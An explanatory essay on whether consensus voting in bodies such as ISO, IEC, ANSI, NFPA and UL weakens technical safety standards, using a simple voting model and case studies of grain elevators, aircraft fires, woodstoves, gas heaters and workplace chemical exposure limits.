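# Does Consensus Voting Weaken Technical Safety Standards?

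## How consensus voting works and how it could weaken a safety rule

A technical safety standard sets out the requirements a product, process or installation must meet to count as safe, such as how much weight an office chair must hold or what pressure a boiler must withstand. Governments write some standards. Many others come from standards bodies, which run committees of manufacturers, users, testing laboratories, officials and academics. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic engineering, do this worldwide. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the bodies that run such committees and approves the standards they produce as American National Standards.

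Most of these committees produce consensus standards. Their rules require broad agreement and a response to objections, but usually not unanimity. Critics argue that requiring broad agreement gives reluctant members leverage over the text, which leads to weak limits, vague wording and delays. Defenders reply that it also brings in people who know the technology and produces rules that companies follow. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, where standards committees, legislatures and developers are all writing safety rules.

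Both sides are arguing about stringency, or how much a rule demands. Stringency obviously depends on a rule's numerical limit, but also on its scope, the force of its wording and how easy it is to check compliance. A committee can make concessions on any of these.

### From proposal to published standard

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the international procedure in Part 1 of their joint Directives. It starts when a national standards body, or another eligible proposer, proposes a new project. The committee's participating members (P-members), the countries that take an active part in its work, then have twelve weeks by default to vote on the proposal. Two-thirds of those voting must approve it. Four or five of the countries in favour, depending on the committee's size, must also name experts to draft the standard.

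A working group of experts then writes a draft, which the committee circulates for at least eight weeks of comment. The committee must respond to every comment, and it revises and recirculates the draft until the chair judges that there is consensus. All national bodies then vote on the draft for twelve weeks, in what ISO and IEC call the enquiry stage. If that vote leads to technical changes, a six-week vote on the final draft normally follows, and nobody may change the technical content after that. A project that passes through every stage at the default pace spends 38 weeks in ballots and consultations, not counting drafting, meetings and second attempts.

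A country that votes against a draft has to give technical reasons, and it cannot make a yes vote conditional on changes to the text. If it loses, it can appeal, first to the parent committee or the technical management board and finally to the organisation's council. Grounds for appeal include a breach of procedure and harm to trade, safety, health or the environment. Work on the draft continues during an appeal, up to and including the final vote.

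American committees follow much the same sequence. *You Can Help*, a US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) guide for prospective committee members, describes four phases: identifying the problem, drafting requirements and tests, building agreement, and voting and then addressing the negative votes. Most groups meet two to four times a year and send out a ballot once or twice. Engineers, designers and other industry representatives tend to do much of the work, alongside consumer advocates, injured people or their survivors, physicians, officials and testing laboratories.

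ANSI (2025) requires accredited standards bodies to hold a public comment period and to reply to each objector in writing, with reasons. If the objection remains unresolved, the body must tell the objector about the right to appeal and report the objection to the whole voting group, whose members may then change their votes. A lone objector therefore cannot stop a text but gets a second chance to persuade the voting group to do so.

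### Definitions and voting rules

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, marked by "the absence of sustained opposition" on matters of substance from any major group with a stake. They also require a process that tries to take account of all views and reconcile conflicting arguments. They add in a note that consensus need not imply unanimity. The committee's leadership judges whether consensus exists, and ISO/IEC tell chairs that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". Chairs must try in good faith to resolve the opposition, but they may proceed if they fail. If a chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can decide whether the draft moves forward.

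ANSI similarly defines consensus as substantial agreement among the parties with a direct and material interest. This requires more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, along with an effort to resolve objections.

ISO and IEC apply two tests at both the enquiry vote and the final vote. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members must be in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, including those of countries that are not P-members, may be against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. When only P-members vote, the one-quarter test is harder to pass, because a draft with exactly two-thirds support has one-third of the votes against it. If forty P-members vote and nobody else does, eleven can stop a standard, making eleven the blocking minority, the smallest group able to defeat a proposal.

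ANSI does not set a single voting threshold. Its example requires that a majority of the committee take part and that two-thirds of those voting approve, not counting abstentions, but each standards body may propose another method. ANSI also limits how many seats a single interest category, such as producers or users, should hold. The limit is one-third on committees that deal with safety, and less than a majority on other committees. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that the 2025 text remains in effect unchanged.

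The one-third limit is flexible. ANSI presents it as the historical criterion for balance, and a committee that exceeds it must seek members from other categories unless ANSI has approved a different formula. Nobody tests whether one interest dominates a committee unless an interested party complains in writing. Even a category that stays within its third can block a safety standard when another member abstains. If producers hold three of nine seats and all vote no, the draft passes with exactly two-thirds when the other six vote yes. If one of those six abstains, the draft gets five of eight votes, or 62.5%, and fails.

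European standards bodies weight votes by country, and the ballot on North American electricity standards weights them by industry segment.

### A model of the ballot

A simple voting model, of a kind long familiar in political science, shows how these thresholds could affect a safety limit. Suppose a committee must choose how strict a limit to set, on a scale where 0 means no rule and higher numbers mean stricter limits. Each member has an ideal level, x, and likes a proposal less the further it is from x in either direction. If the proposal fails, the status quo of 0 remains.

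A member faced with a proposal p compares two distances. The distance from the ideal to the status quo is x. The distance from the ideal to a proposal above it is p − x. The member accepts as long as p − x is no greater than x, which is to say as long as p is at most 2x. Someone whose ideal is 3 will therefore put up with 6 to avoid having no rule at all, and will refuse 7. (Members who find the two options equally good vote yes.)

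Suppose nine members have ideals from 1 to 9. As a proposal gets stricter, it loses the vote of the member at 1, then the member at 2, and so on. A proposal that needs k votes has to satisfy the member with the k-th highest ideal, who is called the pivotal voter. The strictest proposal that can pass is twice the pivotal voter's ideal.

| Votes needed out of nine | Pivotal voter's ideal | Strictest proposal that can pass |
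|---|---|---|
| 5 (simple majority) | 5 | 10 |
| 6 (two-thirds) | 4 | 8 |
| 7 (two-thirds in favour and no more than one-quarter against) | 3 | 6 |
| 9 (unanimity) | 1 | 2 |

ISO's two tests together require seven yes votes here, because three noes out of nine is more than a quarter. The ceiling is 10 under a simple majority and 6 under ISO's rule. Unanimity lowers it to 2, because the most reluctant member then sets the limit for everyone.

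The rule that passes can be below the ceiling, because the drafters may want a less strict one. A high vote requirement weakens a new rule only if the drafters want a stricter rule than the pivotal voter would accept. If they want 5, they propose 5, and it passes whether five, six or seven votes are required. If they want 9, they get 9 under simple majority, 8 under two-thirds, 6 under the ISO tests and 2 under unanimity.

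A committee's membership can weaken a standard as much as its voting rule can. If three more members whose ideal is 1 replace those at 4, 5 and 6, and the committee keeps simple majority, the pivotal voter's ideal drops from 5 to 2 and the ceiling falls from 10 to 4. That is lower than the original nine could reach with seven votes required. An observer who saw only the weak result might well blame consensus for it. The model also leaves out whether companies comply. A company that loses the vote on a voluntary standard can decline to follow it, so a limit of 9 that a third of the industry ignores may protect fewer people than a limit of 6 that everyone meets. That possibility is the core of the case for consensus.

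The examples so far started with no rule. Suppose instead that the current rule is 6 and somebody proposes cutting it to 4. The members at 1, 2, 3 and 4 prefer the cut. The member at 5 is equally far from both numbers, so votes yes by the convention above. Five votes are enough under simple majority but one short of two-thirds. The high vote requirement that kept a new rule weak therefore also protects whatever is already in force, whether strict or lax.

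The protected zone widens quickly as more votes are required. With six votes required, these nine members can neither raise nor lower a rule that is already between 4 and 6. With seven, the zone runs from 3 to 7, and under unanimity it runs from 1 to 9. This is a problem for the common advice to publish a modest rule first and tighten it later. Starting from no rule, seven members would accept 6. But if the committee starts with 4, only the five members from 5 upwards prefer 6, and the increase fails. The middle members were willing to go as high as 6 because the alternative was no rule, and adopting 4 removes that alternative.

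In real committees, members trade one clause against another, learn from test results and change their minds, and the comment rounds exist to let them do so. The model shows only the direction in which the voting rule shifts the standard when members' preferences don't change.

### Lower numbers, vaguer words and delay

A committee that cannot get enough votes for a strict and precise rule can lower the numerical requirement, make the wording vaguer or postpone the decision. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese has made the best-known case that consensus encourages all three. *Is Consensus an Appropriate Basis for Regulatory Policy?* (2001) lists six "pathologies": a preference for tractable problems over important ones, imprecision, the lowest common denominator, greater use of time and resources, unrealistic expectations, and additional sources of conflict. Coglianese also objects on grounds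 of accountability, arguing that consensus turns an official who is supposed to seek the overall public interest into a facilitator or one more negotiating partner.

That critique concerned US regulators, particularly their use of negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency bargains over a draft regulation with the interests it will affect. Consensus there means unanimity unless the negotiators agree on another definition. Unanimity is the strictest voting rule in the model, so findings made under it apply less strongly to a two-thirds ballot.

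The 2 in the model is the lowest common denominator, because the committee keeps cutting the limit until it gets the last vote it needs. Vague wording can also weaken a rule, and it is harder to spot because the number can stay the same. If a standard says a heater "shall" switch off when it tips over, that is a requirement, but if it says "should", that is a recommendation, which a manufacturer can ignore and still claim to meet the standard. Phrases such as "where practicable" have a similar effect because each side can read its own view into them and vote yes. ANSI treats a switch between "shall" and "should" as a substantive change, meaning one that directly and materially affects how people use the standard. A committee that makes the switch late must put the change out for public comment and report it to its voting members. This slows late attempts to strengthen a rule as much as late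 attempts to weaken it.

Delay can happen without anyone deciding on it, and it favours whoever prefers the status quo. However, when an enquiry vote fails, ISO and IEC allow the committee to ballot a revised draft, return to the comment stage, cancel the work or turn the text into a Technical Specification, a document of lower standing. A Technical Specification needs two-thirds of the P-members voting and does not have to pass the one-quarter test. A Publicly Available Specification, which committees use for urgent needs, requires only a simple majority, but it lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document. Both kinds of specification may contain binding provisions. For the nine members, these rules give ceilings of 6 for a full International Standard, 8 for a Technical Specification and 10 for a Publicly Available Specification, so a committee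 can in principle adopt a stricter rule by accepting a lower-status document.

Committees may also avoid deadlock by choosing easier subjects. Coglianese and Allen (2003), in *Building Sector-Based Consensus*, reviewed the Common Sense Initiative, a late-1990s programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) brought six industrial sectors together with officials and non-governmental organisations to agree on new policies and business practices. Agreement came slowly, and participants drifted from more significant issues towards projects that nobody opposed, such as training manuals and case studies. Coglianese and Allen found quite modest accomplishments at best and held the consensus rule partly responsible. Their explanation fits the events, but there was no parallel programme with the same participants and a different decision rule to compare, and voluntary schemes often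 disappoint for other reasons.

Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, counted only 35 final rules from thirteen years of negotiated rulemaking, while the federal government was publishing more than 3,000 final rules a year by the ordinary route. Opponents challenged six of the EPA's twelve negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for the agency's rules in general. Coglianese found that the 35 rules took an average of 835 days from the announcement of talks to publication. The quickest, on drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days. The slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took 2,528 days, and one party walked out during the process.

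These results undercut the promise that negotiation saves time and prevents lawsuits. They do not bear directly on stringency, since a rule can be strict or weak however long it takes. Slowness also counts against consensus only if the alternative is faster. CPSC, which deals with both voluntary standards and federal regulations, tells consumers that committees can typically finish a voluntary standard faster than the government can finish a regulation.

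In *Collaborative Environmental Law* (Orts and Coglianese 2007), a debate between the two scholars, Eric Orts argued that Coglianese's critique assumes a correct answer from which negotiators depart. Orts held that science can estimate a risk but cannot settle how much risk is too much for a particular population. He added that officials who decide alone are not neutral judges of that either, because lobbyists and campaign donors influence them too. Coglianese answered that officials should consult widely, but with the aim of making the best decision for the public rather than securing agreement. Orts's objection still applies to any test that treats the regulator's number as the right one. A rule set by a regulator is a useful comparison, but it can itself be too weak or too strict.

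### Forces that push standards up

Reluctant members do not always keep consensus standards weak. *Technical Standards in Health and Safety Regulation* (2019), a chapter in a handbook on standardisation law, notes that private bodies in some industries set stricter health and safety standards than the government does. Such standards also support an auditing, testing and certification industry, which gives companies a reason to comply and checks that they have. Private bodies include more than formal consensus committees, so this is only limited evidence in favour of consensus voting, but it does show that standards set outside government need not be weak.

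Liability is one reason a company might want a demanding standard. If its product injures someone, a careful manufacturer can defend itself in court by showing that it met a respected industry standard. A careless manufacturer may be tempted to keep the standard low, because the injured person's lawyer could use a strict one to show that the company did too little. Insurers have a simpler interest in strict standards, because they pay for the damage when equipment burns or bursts. They can raise premiums or refuse cover for a plant that falls short. ANSI names insurance among the interest categories that a committee may recognise, so insurers can also argue their case as committee members.

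In the model, pressures like these raise the members' ideals. If every ideal rises by one, the ceiling rises by two under any voting rule. It goes from 6 to 8 when seven votes are required, and from 2 to 4 under unanimity.

The threat of regulation instead changes what members expect if they fail to agree. Since 1981, US law has required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to prefer a voluntary standard to its own rule if the standard would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to comply with it substantially. An industry that wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to write an adequate standard. Suppose the nine members expect a regulator to impose 4 if they fail. Nobody whose ideal is 4 or more will vote for anything lower, so even a committee that requires unanimity ends up at 4, where before it could reach only 2. Advocates of such threats seldom mention that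 a credible threat of a mediocre rule can also block a stricter standard. Without the threat, a committee that requires seven votes could pass 6, because the members at 3 and 4 would accept it to avoid having no rule. Once they expect a regulator to impose 4, they vote against 6.

A firm that has already paid for a safety measure also gains when a standard makes it compulsory, because competitors that skipped it lose their price advantage. The trade publication ISHN reported that, according to one source, members of the committee writing ANSI's Z10 standard for workplace safety and health programmes disagreed over whether to make employers pay for safety training. Most large corporations already did so, while small firms might not have had the resources. Such self-interest can raise a standard, but the extra demands will follow what the leading firms already do, which may or may not address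 the main hazards. CPSC observes that rival firms also have a reason to cooperate, because a good safety record raises consumer confidence in the whole industry.

Accidents sometimes change what everyone wants from a standard at the same time. *Standards Setting in the United States*, a chapter of a 1992 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, reports that boiler explosions averaged 1,400 a year when the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote its boiler code, and that they nearly stopped once most states and cities had adopted it. Engineers wrote the code but public authorities enforced it, so the fall in explosions does not show how much a voluntary code would have achieved alone. It also does not show whether a different voting rule would have changed the code's contents.

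### What a fair test needs

A fair test of whether consensus voting weakens standards would compare standards for the same hazard. Standards for toys and refineries differ in so many ways that comparing their strictness would reveal little about the effect of voting. Before looking at the results, researchers would also need to choose a measure of strictness that covers scope, wording and verification as well as numerical limits. A committee that keeps its numerical limit but changes "shall" to "should" has weakened the rule, and comparing only the limits would miss the change.

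The best evidence on whether consensus voting weakens safety standards would come from an organisation that changed its voting rule while its members and the legal force of its standards stayed the same. Such cases are rare. When a regulator takes over from a committee, the voting rule, the decision-makers and the penalties for ignoring the result all change together, and any of these changes could explain a stricter outcome.

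Comparisons of how long negotiated rulemaking takes can easily mislead. *Assessing Consensus* re-examines a 1992 study in which Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong compared four negotiated EPA rules with a larger group of the agency's substantial rules. The negotiated rules took 778 days on average and the whole group took 1,108, a saving of eleven months that a government review later cited. But the medians were 868 and 872 days, a difference of only four days. Averages for finished rules also leave out failed negotiations. By the end of 1996, agencies had abandoned thirteen negotiations, nearly a fifth of those they had announced, and nineteen more were still pending. A study of published safety standards has the same problem because it leaves out proposals that failed in committee.

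Ballot results are a poor guide to how consensus voting affected a rule, because drafters can usually guess what the pivotal voter will accept and weaken the text before they send it out. A committee that approves nearly everything may have no blocking minority, or it may have one whose objections are so well known that nobody submits text it would reject. Early drafts, comments and withdrawn proposals are better evidence than the final count.

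The effect of a high vote requirement also depends on whether a proposal would tighten or loosen safety rules. A study of first-time rules could detect that the requirement led to weaker limits, but it would miss the strict rules that the requirement kept from being loosened. A study of attempts to loosen existing rules could detect that protection but would miss the weaker limits in new rules.

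## Private and public standards for the same hazards

In the 1980s the political scientist Ross Cheit looked for hazards that both a private body and a US federal agency had regulated, so that he could judge each set of rules against the other (*Setting Safety Standards*, 1990). He found few, because federal agencies had seldom written rules for the hazards that private standards covered. American private organisations had about 32,000 standards in 1983, most of them on matters such as screw threads, and ANSI classed roughly 900 of those it had approved as health and safety standards. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit company that tests products for a fee, had more than 500 safety standards in force, while CPSC had 21, and the two overlapped only on woodstoves.

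Cheit ended up with four pairs of private and public standards, covering grain elevators, aircraft fires, woodstoves and gas space heaters. Cheit used committee and agency records and 72 detailed interviews, and watched the grain elevator committee argue over its text in July 1985.

### Grain elevators and aircraft

A grain elevator is a storage plant in which a belt of buckets lifts grain into tall bins. Moving grain throws off dust, and a dense cloud of dust can explode. The first explosion is often small, but it shakes loose dust from floors and rafters, which then fuels much bigger explosions. Between 1976 and 1987, 273 explosions in the US grain industry killed 146 people. An operator can reduce the danger by keeping sparks and hot machinery away from the dust, or by removing the dust.

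The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) has engineers, firefighters, manufacturers and insurers among its members. Its volunteer committees draft standards and vote on them by letter, and the wider membership then votes at a convention. NFPA began work on grain dust more than fifty years before the federal workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), considered a rule. But on removing dust, its standard (NFPA 61B) required only that "dust shall be removed concurrently with operations". It did not specify how much dust was too much, so nobody could say when an operator had broken it. After five explosions killed 59 people in one week of December 1977, OSHA cited companies under a general duty clause because it had no grain elevator standard of its own. Under that clause, it had to prove, among other things, that there was a recognised hazard. It offered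 NFPA 61B as proof, but the commission that hears appeals against OSHA citations refused to rely on such ambiguous wording.

OSHA published its own rule on December 31, 1987. Operators had to act once the dust in three priority areas was more than one-eighth of an inch deep. The rule covered existing elevators as well as new ones, while most of NFPA 61B applied only to new ones, so OSHA's rule was much stricter. It took ten years to develop, and a federal appeals court then told OSHA to reconsider whether the industry could afford the dust limit.

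NFPA's committee members said that there was no scientific basis for a numerical limit on dust. Industry research had found that a layer of one-hundredth of an inch could spread an explosion, and a limit based on that finding would have meant banning dust altogether. Yet the committee had told operators to clean grain driers every 168 hours, a figure it chose only because that is the length of a week. Continental Grain, whose representative chaired the committee, set a limit of one-eighth of an inch in its in-house rules. Cheit found two better explanations for the lack of a number: members regarded cleaning as a matter for each plant's managers, and they feared lawsuits. Although liability can make a careful company want a demanding standard, it led this committee to write a vague one, because a precise limit would have given victims' lawyers something to measure a plant against. The two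 largest explosions of 1977 had led to settlements of about $25 million each.

The text on housekeeping became weaker over successive editions. In 1959 the introduction warned in capital letters that good housekeeping was among the first essentials in preventing dust explosions. The committee moved the warning to an appendix in 1973 and dropped it in 1980. It was more willing to be strict about machinery, and in 1980 it moved several recommendations from the appendix into the binding text, including the use of devices that cut the power when a bucket belt slows down. Some members privately admitted that they hoped this would keep OSHA from regulating.

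The effect of NFPA's voting rules is harder to judge. The main grain trade association refused to take part in the committee's work, and members knew that organised opposition could block or delay a proposal. But insurers were the largest group on the committee, and reluctance to set a dust limit seems to have been widely shared. Cheit's account contains no sign of a majority that wanted a limit but could not get the votes to pass it.

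The same organisation, NFPA, used the same procedure to write a strict standard for fire extinguishers on aircraft. In the early 1980s it revised a neglected document, NFPA 408, to require more than twice as many extinguishers, with one within thirty feet of every passenger. The new version also prohibited carbon dioxide extinguishers and required Halon 1211, a liquefied gas that puts out a fire by interrupting its chemical reaction.

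A fire on an Air Canada flight killed 23 people in June 1983. Under heavy pressure from Congress, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then adopted a rule less than ten months after proposing it. Airlines had to fit smoke detectors in lavatories and extinguishers in lavatory waste bins, and to carry more hand-held extinguishers, at least two of them Halon. The rule was less strict on extinguishers than the private standard, NFPA 408, because it still allowed carbon dioxide extinguishers and required fewer extinguishers overall. But it was broader, since NFPA 408 did not cover smoke detectors, which were outside the committee's remit.

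Fire protection engineers dominated the NFPA committee, and they were used to leaving wide safety margins. Even the airlines' representatives hardly discussed cost. However, Cheit found no evidence that airlines or aircraft manufacturers used the standard, and the FAA official who drafted the government rule did not know it existed until NFPA wrote to suggest it. It is easier to vote for a strict standard if nobody is likely to make you follow it. When the committee considered training crews on live fires, which would have cost airlines money every year, it put this in the appendix as a recommendation.

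### Woodstoves and gas heaters

UL writes its standards differently from NFPA. Its own engineers decide what a product must withstand, test it, and let the manufacturer use the UL label if it passes. UL had been certifying woodstoves against an unpublished standard for more than 25 years before it released the text for comment in 1978. The published version, UL 1482, was 61 pages long. Its most important tests checked whether a hot stove would set fire to the house. Exposed wall surfaces could not get more than 117°F hotter than the room when the stove was at the manufacturer's specified distance from the wall.

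CPSC's rule began with a letter from a retired chemist in Michigan who had started selling stoves and thought their labels were inadequate. The rule required manufacturers to state safe distances and provide installation instructions, and it accepted UL's tests for determining those distances. It set no performance requirements. UL's standard was clearly more demanding, although CPSC required slightly more detailed instructions on installing and cleaning chimneys. Neither addressed stoves' tendency to produce creosote, a tarry residue that collects in chimneys and causes about 60% of woodstove fires.

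UL published its woodstove standard first, then held a ballot on it to get ANSI's approval. It sent the text to 26 interested parties, nearly all of them organisations. Voters from five organisations initially said no, and two of them, from NFPA and the National Bureau of Standards, objected that the standard ignored creosote. UL's staff replied that research under way might eventually make a creosote test possible. They persuaded every objector to switch, often by promising to look at the issue later, and ANSI approved the standard with no unresolved objections. In 1985 UL wrote in an internal memo that it still could not include a creosote test. An engineer told Cheit that there were no plans to develop one unless the industry asked for it and paid.

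The ballot took more than twenty months and left the main gap unchanged. It also could not have weakened the requirements much, because UL kept certifying stoves during the ballot and would have continued even if ANSI had refused approval. UL 1482 was formally a consensus standard, but a company's engineers wrote it, and they needed manufacturers' general support but not their votes.

Compliance with the voluntary standard was at least as good as compliance with the law. Laboratories had certified about 10% of new stoves in 1978 and about 80% by the time CPSC proposed its rule in late 1980. At best about 70% of stoves met the CPSC rule, and the figure may have been below half. Many manufacturers were small family firms that CPSC struggled to reach, and the rule was worded so loosely that some firms stamped the warning into metal, where it was barely readable. UL inspected factories about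 four times a year, and building codes and liability insurers increasingly called for certified stoves. CPSC deserves some credit for UL's success, since the prospect of a federal rule led UL to improve its labels and may have encouraged manufacturers to get certified.

Unvented gas heaters release their exhaust into the room, and the carbon monoxide can kill people in a badly ventilated bedroom. An ANSI committee, Z21, was responsible for the private standard for these heaters, and the testing laboratory of the American Gas Association (AGA) ran its secretariat. The committee had about 35 members. AGA, which represents gas utilities, and the manufacturers' trade association had nine seats each, so each held about a quarter of the seats and together they held about half. A subcommittee made up mainly of utilities and manufacturers did the detailed drafting, and the full committee almost never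 overruled it.

Even so, the committee tightened its heater standard considerably between 1960 and 1980. It added requirements for automatic ignition, lower surface temperatures and better shielding, which raised the typical price of a heater from around $50 to about $180. One type of small bathroom heater, which had caused many injuries, could not meet the new requirements and disappeared from the market.

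The committee would not require an oxygen depletion sensor, a delicate pilot flame that goes out when oxygen in the room runs low, shutting off the gas. A European manufacturer had been selling these sensors since 1961. AGA's laboratory wrote a specification for the sensor but left it optional. CPSC had been planning to ban unvented heaters but decided to require the sensor instead, and adopted AGA's figure of 18% oxygen as the level at which it had to shut off the gas. The government rule was therefore stricter on carbon monoxide, while the private standard covered burns, explosions and other hazards that CPSC's rule did not.

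Manufacturers argued publicly that the sensor was unproven in American conditions, but people in the industry privately gave Cheit other reasons. They thought that carbon monoxide poisoning happened only when customers misused the heater, and that courts would blame the customer but might blame the manufacturer if it fitted a safety device that failed. When CPSC drafted its rule, the committee made the sensor mandatory, but only once AGA decided that a suitable device was available. A standard with a firm number and the word "shall" can still require nothing if it has no start date. CPSC set a start date, sensors soon became standard equipment, and CPSC later revoked its rule because the private standard now required the same thing. CPSC estimated that up to seventy people a year died before the sensor was introduced, but the industry disputed that figure, so nobody knows how many lives the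 sensor saved.

### Whether private standards are lax

Cheit also judged each standard by its likely costs and benefits, counting it as reasonable if there was credible evidence that it did more than trivial good and did not cost far more than it was worth.

| Hazard | Which standard was stricter | Private standard | Government standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain elevators | Government on dust | Too lax | Reasonable |
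| Aircraft fires | Private on extinguishers; only government covered smoke detectors | Too strict | Too strict |
| Woodstoves | Private | Reasonable | Too strict |
| Gas heaters | Government on carbon monoxide; private on other hazards | Reasonable | Reasonable |

In the table, "too strict" means not worth the cost. CPSC's woodstove label counts as too strict even though it required very little, because Cheit saw no evidence that it would achieve anything measurable.

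Only one of the four private standards was too lax. Cheit concluded that government standards tend to be stricter, and are more often excessive, but that nobody should reject a private standard on the assumption that it is weak. The two sides differed more in what they were willing to regulate. Private committees, where engineers were the largest group, would set demanding requirements for equipment, but they disliked telling managers how to run a plant or protecting customers from their own mistakes. They were also reluctant to apply new rules to old buildings or to require technology that only one company sold. The main weaknesses in the private standards, on dust removal, live-fire training, creosote and the oxygen sensor, all follow from this reluctance. Government officials did not share it, but they often knew less about the technology. For example, the FAA put household smoke detectors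 in aircraft lavatories even though UL warned that vibration and unusual air currents might stop them working properly.

Cheit also found partial support for George Eads and Peter Reuter's hypothesis that private committees weaken their standards to appease potential dissenters. Manufacturers complained about costs, and consumer groups had little influence. An engineer from Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, recalled many meetings where the group cast the only negative vote, without effect. But committees also included people whose jobs gave them a reason to want more safety, such as insurers, firefighters, sellers of safety equipment and the utility workers who deal with gas accidents. A company's own delegate could have such a job too, since airlines tend to send a safety engineer rather than an accountant.

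The two NFPA standards are the most useful evidence on voting. The NFPA used the same procedures to produce the laxest of the four private standards, for grain, and the most excessively strict, for aviation. A high vote requirement therefore cannot explain the difference, although it may have made the grain standard harder to fix. The two committees had different members, and grain companies faced a threat of lawsuits over their private standard that airlines apparently did not.

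Four pairs are enough to disprove the claim that private standards are always weaker than government ones, but not to show how often they are weaker. Cheit chose private bodies for their good reputations and left out trade associations, which were the most likely to write weak standards, so the results probably make private standards look better than they generally are. The pairs also come from the small set of hazards where an agency had chosen to step in, and agencies may step in where private standards are unusually poor or where an accident has caused an outcry. CPSC designed both its rules to fill gaps in private ones, so they are weak evidence of what it would have written from scratch. As in any comparison of a committee with a regulator, the two sides of each pair differ in much more than their voting rules.

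### Workplace chemicals

Private and government limits on chemicals in workplace air allow a much larger comparison, because both are concentrations of the same substances. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) sets the private limits. Despite its name, ACGIH is a private scientific association. Federal, state and local health officials founded it in 1938, and its members now also come from universities and industry. Its Threshold Limit Values are its estimates of how much of a chemical a typical worker can breathe without harm.

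OSHA copied its first limits from ACGIH's. The law that created OSHA in 1970 let it adopt existing consensus standards during its first two years without the usual rulemaking. In 1971 it gave legal force to ACGIH's 1968 list, which already applied to government contractors. Most of the limits on that list were based on evidence from the 1950s and 1960s.

Once the two years were over, OSHA had to go through a full rulemaking to change a limit. In 1980 the Supreme Court made this harder in a case about benzene. The leading opinion required OSHA to show that long-term exposure at the existing limit was more likely than not to pose a significant risk. In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up by issuing a single rule that tightened or otherwise revised 212 limits and added 164 new ones, relying largely on numbers that other bodies had proposed. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1992. It held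 that OSHA had to show, for each limit, that the existing risk was significant and that the affected industries had the technology and the money to comply. In March 1993 OSHA went back to enforcing the 1971 limits.

*Protecting Workers from Adverse Chemical Exposure* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2012) compares OSHA's legal exposure limits with ACGIH's voluntary ones. OSHA had issued new or revised limits for only sixteen chemicals in about forty years, while ACGIH had kept revising its list, which covered roughly twice as many chemicals as OSHA's. The voluntary limit was stricter than the legal one for at least 51.8% of the chemicals compared.

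Since both lists had the same starting point, the later gap must come from how each body revises its limits and what it is trying to achieve. At ACGIH, a committee member reviews the published research and drafts a proposal, and the rest of the committee comments. The board publishes the proposal, takes public comments for six months, and decides by majority vote. OSHA has to consider whether companies can afford a limit and have the equipment to meet it. ACGIH does not consider either, although it did take practicality into account in earlier revisions.

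A majority vote of the board is not consensus in ANSI's sense, so ACGIH's limits are privately written but are not consensus standards, even though they became law under a provision meant for such standards. They show that a private body can be stricter than a regulator, but not whether it would have been as strict if reluctant companies had held a blocking minority. In 1992 a court stopped the regulator from tightening its own limits by demanding separate proof for each of hundreds of them. That demand preserved the existing lax limits, much as a blocking minority would have.

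It is also unclear whether ACGIH could have been so strict if its limits had been binding. OSHA's attempt to turn a large set of recommended limits into law ended in court. Companies have less reason to fight limits they are free to ignore, but they sometimes fight them anyway. A solvent manufacturers' association sued ACGIH over its limits, and a federal district court ruled in 2005 that ACGIH had a constitutional right to publish them. In 2008 the court treated the limits as statements of opinion, which protects ACGIH from many other lawsuits.

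### Company influence on the private limits

A limit can be stricter than the law and still be too weak. In 1988 Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem charged in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* that companies had shaped ACGIH's limits. According to Cheit, the paper identified 104 substances for which ACGIH had relied heavily or entirely on unpublished communications from companies. ACGIH then had limits for about 600 substances, so this was roughly one in six. Ziem and Castleman made the case again in 1989, and Roach and Rappaport added criticism in 1990.

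The charge also matters for consensus committees, because voting rules do not control the kind of influence it describes. A company that supplies the only data on a chemical can affect the limit without a seat or a vote. One possible defence is that manufacturers often had the only records of what their workers had breathed, so a committee that ignored those records would have known even less. But since the communications were unpublished, outsiders could not check whether the companies had left anything out.

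ACGIH has maintained that its limits are scientific opinions, which expert committees reach by reviewing peer-reviewed research. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report that its procedure became more transparent in response to the criticism of the 1980s. Each draft now gives the reasons for the proposed limit, lists the studies behind it and states its limitations. These reforms address the complaint about secrecy well, but they do not settle whether the limits ACGIH had already based on company letters were too high. OSHA's legal limits date from well before the reforms.

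### Whether voluntary limits reduce exposure

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, economists at the Universities of South Carolina and Pittsburgh, tested whether chemical plants act on ACGIH's limits. They used air samples that OSHA inspectors had collected from devices worn by workers, whereas earlier research on voluntary programmes had mostly used pollution figures that companies reported themselves. The data covered 75 chemicals at 1,103 plants between 1984 and 2009, in the 29 states where federal OSHA enforces the law.

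The study measured exposure as the ratio of each reading to the legal limit. A worker who breathes 40 units of a chemical with a legal limit of 100 has a ratio of 0.4. If OSHA halves the limit to 50 and the ratio stays at 0.4, the worker's exposure must have halved too, to 20. To find the effect of ACGIH's voluntary limits, the study tested whether the ratio was lower when those limits were further below OSHA's. This was possible because the gap varied between chemicals and over time.

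Voluntary limits had a small effect. On average, plants reduced exposure by about a tenth of what ACGIH's limits called for. They responded most at the 95th percentile of exposure, where a 1% cut in the voluntary limit went with a 0.42% fall in exposure. When the legal limit fell, plants cut exposure by almost the full amount on average.

If ACGIH recommends a limit 50% below the legal one, these estimates, taken at face value, imply that exposure would fall by around 5% on average. OSHA could achieve about as much by lowering the legal limit by 5%. The average slightly understates the effect of the voluntary limits, because it includes plants that were already well below them and had no reason to change. The figure of 0.42 is a better guide to what happens where the danger is greatest, but even that is less than half of the reduction ACGIH recommends.

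These estimates are uncertain because inspectors do not visit plants at random, and plants may operate differently while inspectors are there. OSHA also changed its limits so rarely that the estimate for legal limits probably depends on fewer changes than the one for voluntary limits. ACGIH may also tighten a limit just as new research is alarming plant managers, in which case the research would explain some of the small effect. Still, the gap between the two estimates, a tenth and nearly the whole, is so wide that these problems would have to be severe to account for it.

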